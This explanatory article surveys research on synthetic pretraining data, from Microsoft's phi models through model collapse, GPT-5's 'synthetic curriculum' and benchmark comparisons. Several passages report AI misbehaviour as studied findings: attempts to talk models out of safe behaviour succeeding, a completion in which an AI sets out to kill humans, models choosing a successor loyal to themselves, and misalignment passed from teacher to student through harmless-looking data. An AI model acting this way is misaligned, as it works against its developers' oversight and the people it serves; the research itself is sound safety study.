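Bubeck and his co-authors on phi-1.5 also hoped that training a model on little web text would make it repeat less of the web's abuse. They wrote 86 prompts designed to provoke offensive text and graded the completions by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34, Llama 2 7B on 54 and Falcon-7B, another open model, on 50. phi-1.5 passed on 47, and the other two on fewer than 20 each. phi-1.5 still failed about two in five prompts, even though its developers wrote and graded the test.

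Li and colleagues prompted models to describe the first act of an AI that had just become self-aware. In Falcon-7B's completion, the AI set out to kill all the humans. In Llama 2's, it tried to work out what it was made of. In phi-1.5's, it resolved to understand the motives behind its instructions, and the text turned into a short lecture on theory of mind. They suggest that models trained on the web fall back on science fiction. Others later tested this idea properly.

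Microsoft's further results are mixed. On ToxiGen, which measures how readily a model produces hateful sentences about 13 demographic groups, phi-1.5 was safest, Phi-2 came second and Llama-7B last. That order fits the theory, since Phi-2's data included web pages. But the Phi-3 team later tested Phi-2, which had received no safety training, in simulated conversations. Attempts to talk it out of safe behavior succeeded 15.0 percent of the time, nearly the same as the 15.6 percent for Mistral 7B. For Phi-3, the company added safety training after pretraining and had a red team, testers who act as attackers, look for failures. Microsoft wrote that careful data selection is "not sufficient" to guard against every safety problem.

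The phi-1.5 comparison is about what the training text contains, but Ronen Eldan made a separate argument about its source. He told Turing Post that it was "a huge benefit" for every entry in a dataset to come from a model already aligned for safety, and that web data had proved much worse in the team's experience. He added that developers should still test the finished model.

### Removing bad text and adding good text

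Pratyush Maini, who had questioned phi-1.5's scores, helped run the most direct test of filtering. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. After the usual safety training, nearly all harmful requests to the models failed. The researchers then finetuned the models on harmless school arithmetic, which is known to weaken safety training, and repeated the requests.

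| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags on unsafe passages as well | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without harmful material does not learn how to respond to it. The gains came from synthetic text, most of it written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This supports the phi recipe's use of synthetic data but counts against relying on filtering alone. The warning tags worked only when they were present from pretraining, and adding them during finetuning left the success rate at about 30 percent.

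Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a Harvard group, went further and added bad text on purpose. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
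|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. A model trained on many toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly, so engineers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than a tenth of the data, and strong steering hurt general language ability, especially in the model trained on 4chan. The experiment also concerns offensive language in very small models, and safety involves much more than that.

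Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the science-fiction idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models dilemmas with two options, such as whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic stories of AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1 percent of the data, reduced it to 9 percent.

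The stories depicted the same dilemmas as the questions, which would count as contamination in a test of ability. Tice and colleagues therefore held back 1,503 questions for which they had generated no stories, and on these the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. The effect persisted after further training. When both models had the same safety training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. Training on the stories lowered average performance on general tests by two to four points. It is not yet known whether multiple-choice answers predict what a capable model does when it acts on its own.

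A model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI was worse than the ordinary model before safety training and better after it, an odd result that agrees with the Harvard experiment. Researchers also disagree about timing. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports an advantage from adding safety data in the first fifth of pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from the last tenth.

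### Traits that pass through harmless text

Eldan's argument assumes that a good teacher writes good text. A bad teacher might also write text that looks good, and researchers have found a version of this that they call subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues published the original experiment in Nature in 2026, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded improperly formatted lists, then finetuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. For most animals, the student named that animal as its favorite more often than a control student did.

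The usual explanation is that the same parameters produce both the preference and the choice of numbers, so training a copy of the model to match the teacher's numbers also pushes the copy toward the teacher's preference. One student model gave Donald Trump as its favorite politician 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent for its control. But Ministral 8B, a Mistral model, showed almost no effect.

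Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, an inexpensive finetuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters and usually faded when they changed the system prompt. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a preference passed to a 160-million-parameter model even when they trained all of it. LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, though the effect is clearly fragile.

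The team started phi-1.5 from random parameters and trained it on text from OpenAI's models, so the risk of inheriting hidden traits depends on whether they pass between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues found that they do, but weakly. Among students whose preference exceeded that of every control, the median gain was 35 percentage points for copies of the teacher and 2.5 between two different architectures. On this evidence, the risk to phi from its teachers' hidden traits was small. However, the experiments used thousands of short examples, while phi-1.5 was trained on billions of tokens.

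More serious traits than a favorite animal can also pass from teacher to student. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a misaligned teacher made a student partly misaligned through benign data. An aligned teacher repaired a misaligned student, even with data similar to the text that had corrupted the student. This supports Eldan, but it also means a developer cannot judge a teacher by reading its output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) offers a way to detect and block such transfer without knowing the trait in advance.

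Some developers now use an aligned teacher deliberately. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering harmful pages out of the pretraining data, then training a separate safety teacher from the same pretrained model as the final model. The final model learned from this teacher and a second one chosen for ability. It generated its own text and was corrected using the teachers' predictions for each token. Tang and colleagues found that this method passes on preferences more consistently, and with less training, than lists of numbers do. Because transfer is strongest between copies of the same model, the final model could pick up any flaws in the safety teacher along with the teacher's good behavior.

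## 2024 to 2026: model collapse, GPT-5 and the shortage of human text

A teacher model can also harm its student models by leaving things out of the text it generates. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. If collapse were unavoidable, generated text could not relieve a shortage of human text for long.

### How models collapse

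In a 2024 Nature paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues traced model collapse mainly to sampling. If a phrase has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each document a model writes, there is a 37 percent chance that none of a million documents will contain it. A successor trained only on those documents has no evidence that the phrase exists, and later models cannot recover it. Common phrases survive, so the text becomes less varied with each generation. Errors from imperfect training also build up.

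The group tested this on OPT-125m, a small Meta model, which they finetuned on Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the articles, the model generated the next 64 tokens, until the output was as large as the original dataset. The researchers finetuned the next generation of the model on that output and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, a form of loss that corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles, but the damage was minor when they mixed in a random tenth of the articles at each generation. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

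The test was harsh because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so tends to drop rare ones. They also trained on the output without selecting the better parts.

### Bubeck's reply: checking the output

Bubeck had answered the objection in November 2023, when an earlier version of the paper was already circulating. He agreed with Albergotti that letting a model generate random text and training on it in a loop "is going to go in a bad direction", but said his team specified the text it wanted, then used other models to filter and check the results.

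Albergotti illustrated the checking with an example in which ChatGPT writes a large set of multiplication problems and gets only 10 percent of the answers right. A calculator-like program discards the wrong answers, and a small model trains on the rest. The program adds information that ChatGPT lacks about which answers are correct, so the small model could become better at multiplication than ChatGPT. But the problems that remain are probably mostly easy ones, so a filter that guarantees accuracy can still reduce variety.

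Many subjects have no tool that can check answers as reliably as a calculator checks arithmetic. Developers can test a program by running it, but they have no similar test for an essay on the causes of a war. They can ask another model to review the essay, or generate several answers to a question and keep the most common one. This vote removes occasional errors, but if the model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and developers will keep it.

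Developers can also keep the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained successive models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. Loss rose with each generation when the new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier text. The amount of text does not explain the difference, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the original with ever larger synthetic datasets.

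For a much simpler linear model, the group worked out how the error grows over n generations:

- If new data replaces old, each generation adds the same amount, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, and the total grows in proportion to n.
- If ever larger synthetic datasets replace the old data, the additions shrink as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, but the total still grows without limit.
- If all the data accumulates, they shrink as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9, and the total never exceeds 1.65.

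The language models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories used as real data. In a similar test with an image generator, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated. Still, the collapse in the Nature paper depends heavily on throwing away human text, which no developer has to do. Keeping that text avoids the worst of the collapse, but it doesn't increase the supply.

### Phi-4 and its teacher

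In April 2024, Bubeck told Quach that with generated text "you're not going to create new knowledge," though he said a model could explain existing knowledge much more cleanly. In December, he and his co-authors wrote in the phi-4 report that the model had substantially surpassed its teacher, GPT-4o, at answering science and mathematics questions.

Abdin and colleagues trained phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens from these sources:

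| Source | Share of training | Distinct tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Papers, books and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Synthetic text and rewritten pages made up 55 percent of the tokens used in training but about 18 percent of the distinct tokens. The team repeated this material because extra passes over synthetic text raised MMLU scores more than fresh web pages did.

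The team attributes this to the order of the words. A person may write the answer to a math problem before the working, so in pretraining a model has to predict the answer before any reasoning appears. A model generates a solution one token at a time, so each step follows from the text before it.

Phi-4 still depended on human writing. The team generated synthetic documents from excerpts of web pages, books and code, and found that small errors in these excerpts could severely degrade the resulting documents. Human-written questions were also much more effective than generated ones.

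Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH, two of the 13 tests in the report's main comparison. The table shows those two and five of the others.

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| PhiBench (the team's own original questions) | 56.2 | 72.4 |
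| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

The team wrote the PhiBench questions itself and used them to guide phi-4's development, yet the teacher model scored 16 points higher on them. Phi-4's good results on new contest problems make contamination an unlikely explanation for its MATH score.

Phi-4 overtook its teacher model, GPT-4o, on GPQA only after preference training, which pushes a model toward the better of two responses. It scored 47.3 after finetuning, below GPT-4o, and 56.1 after preference training. For part of this stage, the team took problems with known answers, had a model complete each solution many times from different points, and checked the results against those answers. This identified individual tokens that sharply raised or lowered the chance of a correct result, and the team trained phi-4 to prefer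 the helpful ones.

Abdin and colleagues argue that the SimpleQA score understates phi-4's quality. They had trained the model to decline questions it could not answer, and an earlier version scored higher by guessing. This is a reasonable defense of phi-4's behavior, but it doesn't explain a 36-point gap, and they acknowledge that the model very rarely answers these questions correctly.

A side experiment shows the difference between skills and factual knowledge more clearly. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with Phi-3-medium, which was also trained on web pages. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. These results fit Bubeck's concession and resemble those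 of phi-1.5, which had gained much more in reasoning than in knowledge.

### GPT-5 and the "synthetic curriculum"

Bubeck moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a notice on the company's forum, lists him as a presenter of the GPT-5 launch on 7 August 2025. According to the transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, he said OpenAI had used o3, an earlier model, to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics in a way the raw web never could. He said people in the industry often saw synthetic data as a cheap way to get more text, but that OpenAI's breakthrough was to create "the right kind of data".

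He added that this "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", with each generation of models doing more to produce the training data for the next. In 2023 he had similarly suggested to Albergotti that the phi techniques could help large models such as GPT-4 improve themselves. Such a loop resembles the one in the Nature paper but differs in what developers add at each turn, such as human text, checks or known answers. Bubeck did not say how OpenAI had checked o3's curriculum. He also did not compare GPT-5 with a version trained without it, so his account does not show how much the curriculum helped.

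At the launch and in the 2023 article, Bubeck argued that models can learn better from generated text than from web text, which could be true whether or not web text is running out. He did not claim at the launch that synthetic text overcomes the shortage of human text. In the 2023 article, it was Albergotti who wrote that synthetic text may be necessary because human data is running short.

OpenAI had released two downloadable models, gpt-oss, in the same week. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, pointed out that they did very well on some benchmarks and oddly badly on others, including SimpleQA. They were strong on science but weak on popular culture. Phi-4 has a similar profile, but that is weak evidence that the models were trained in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company trained them on mostly English text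 with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. Human text selected with that focus could produce the same gaps.

Other developers have said more about rewriting human text than about writing textbooks from scratch. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper by DatologyAI, names Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report substantial use of rewritten text or gains from it. Bubeck, however, mentions only a curriculum in his description of GPT-5.

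### Rewritten pages against textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), at Meta and elsewhere, compared the two methods directly in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had Mistral 7B rewrite web pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and write textbooks on topics drawn from the web. They measured the models' loss on a varied collection of human text.

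| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner, with large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

This is evidence against training on textbooks alone, at least for general language. The advantage of the one-third textbook mixture also seemed to shrink in larger models, which suggests the phi recipe suits small models best. But the test text contained no code or mathematics, the areas where phi-1.5 had gained most. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning it up.

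*BeyondWeb* tests the data wall more directly, though DatologyAI, whose researchers ran the experiments, has a commercial interest in the result. They trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion real tokens and continuations by Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% |
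| 20 billion real tokens | 46.2% |
| DatologyAI's mixture of real and rewritten text | 50.4% |

DatologyAI concludes that carefully made synthetic text can overcome the data wall. The experiment shows that synthetic text can beat an equal amount of real text on these benchmarks. But Llama had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and the paper acknowledges that its continuations may have brought in outside knowledge. A developer who had already used all the world's text would have no teacher model trained on more.

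The same paper offers one of the better tests of the strong form of Bubeck's thesis, because the researchers trained models of two sizes on both good and ordinary text, using 180 billion tokens each time. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on DatologyAI's mixture scored 60.8 percent, while a model with 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary web text scored 56.6 percent, so good data did substitute for size. But going from 3 to 8 billion parameters added 2.9 points on the good text and 3.1 on the ordinary text. The better data therefore raised the scores without noticeably changing how they grew with size, although two sizes are too few to settle the matter.

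### Forecasts for synthetic text

If generated text is to replace human text, developers need to know how long more of it keeps helping. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied this for mathematics. Their system, SynthLLM, extracts concepts from web documents, recombines them across documents and has open models write questions and answers about them. They trained existing Llama models further on this material and fitted the error rate on MATH with a modified scaling law:

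L = E + B/(D₀ + D^β)

D is the number of synthetic tokens, and D₀ represents what the model had already learned about the subject in pretraining. E is the error that would remain with unlimited synthetic data, and B and β are fitted constants. Using smaller datasets, the group correctly predicted the results at 4.5 billion tokens, when the 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.0 percent accuracy and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3 percent.

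The paper's best-known claims are that gains level off at around 300 billion tokens and that the smaller model needs 4 trillion tokens to approach its best performance, compared with 1 trillion for the larger one. The 300 billion figure is 67 times the largest amount of data tested, and the 4 trillion figure is almost 900 times that amount.

| Synthetic tokens | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
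|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 300 billion (forecast) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (forecast) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (forecast) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

The formula predicts that the smaller model will eventually overtake the larger one, which is a good reason to distrust its forecasts that far out. The study also covers only further training in one subject with checkable answers, so it provides little evidence about replacing web data in pretraining.

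*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) presents an open synthetic dataset of 191 billion tokens, covering 19 fields at high-school, college and professional level. When a student model answers a question wrongly, a teacher model diagnoses the likely misconception and writes an explanation to correct it, which becomes part of the dataset. The paper reports substantial gains for small models with a fixed amount of computing.

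### The teacher's debt to scale

Skeptics object that a strong teacher is itself a product of scale. Phi-4 depended on GPT-4o, as phi-1 had on GPT-3.5. But a teacher that rewrites existing pages does not have to be enormous. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were better training data than those by a 3-billion version. A 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one, and its rewrites into clear prose were worse. DatologyAI likewise found little benefit from using models above 3 billion parameters for rewriting. Even these smaller models were trained on a lot of data, however. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than phi-4 processed.

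Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, used no outside teacher model. They pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, found pairs of related documents in that text, and trained the model to write one document in a pair when given the other. They used it to generate 75 billion new tokens, then trained a new model on the real and generated text together for a total of 200 billion tokens, counting repeats. For comparison, they trained one model on the 10 billion real tokens repeated 20 times and another on 200 billion different real tokens.

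Average accuracy on six question-answering tests was 47.7 percent with repetition, 50.0 percent with the generated text and 53.2 percent with the additional real text. The generated text therefore gave 42 percent of the gain from having 20 times as much human text. In a larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a budget of a trillion tokens, it gave 48 percent of the gain, although the comparison model had only about ten times as much real text.

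This is the clearest evidence that a model can extract more from a fixed stock of human text without help from a stronger one, though it gained less than half the benefit of new human text. The researchers also found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7 percent in the larger one, compared with 1.8 percent of the real documents.
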